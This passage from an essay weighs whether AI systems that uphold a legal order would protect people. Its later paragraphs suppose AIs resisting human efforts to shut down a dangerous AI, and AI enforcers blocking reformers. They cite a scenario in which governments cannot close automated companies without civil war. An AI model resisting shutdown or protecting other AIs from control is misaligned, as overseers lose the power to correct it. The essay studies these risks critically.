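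The law would also have to suit both AI systems and people. As McCluskey describes it, the Foresight Institute wants institutions that future agents would rather join than replace. He thinks this goal is valuable but difficult to achieve, because people can barely design such institutions for the Amish and their neighbours. For example, some Amish communities object to the bright orange safety triangles that governments want on their buggies. A rule that all dealings must be voluntary doesn't settle this dispute, because people disagree about whether a road is someone's property or a shared resource.

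Even a law that AIs obeyed would protect only part of what people need. It could forbid the theft of a field but still let an automated company outbid the people who depend on it for food. Suppose people receive 60 of the 100 units of income in an economy, and AI then makes the economy ten times as large while people's share falls to 6%. They would still receive 60 units, and manufactured goods might be much cheaper. But if the price of land had risen tenfold, their income would buy only a tenth as much land.

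People would be safer if they already owned land and shares in AI companies when this happened. They would also need legal limits on pollution, water use and waste heat, and the AIs would have to see those limits as part of the legal order they were defending. An AI that wanted a dependable legal order might see them that way if it thought that ignoring one law would weaken the others.

### When resistance blocks good changes

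Agents that defend an existing order may also defend its injustices. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped slaves escape and let officials order bystanders to help catch them. Many northerners refused to cooperate. Punishing people who won't help with enforcement can make a law more stable, as it did in the models of prepaid enforcement, whether or not the law is just. A state with AI enforcers would need less cooperation from bystanders and officials. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could let a state stop all protest before it begins.

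AIs that defend a shared environment may mistake a reformer for a threat, since both try to change something that others rely on. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 attempts at major change are reckless, and that AIs stop 90% of the reckless attempts but also 5% of the others. They would stop 9 reckless attempts and about 50 others, so about 85% of the attempts they stopped would not have been reckless, and some of those might have made the world better or safer.

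Attempts to control dangerous AI would be especially easy to mistake for attacks. People who discovered that an AI system was dangerous might need to cut its power, take away its chips or close a network. Other AIs that used the same power, chips or network would have reasons to resist, and these are the same reasons the hopeful argument relies on. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments find they can't do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

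An agreed way to change the rules would help AIs distinguish a lawful shutdown from an attack. In the lasting communities that Ostrom studied, most users of a resource could take part in changing the rules for using it. A similar arrangement among AIs would protect people only if people kept enough say to approve a shutdown that many AIs opposed.
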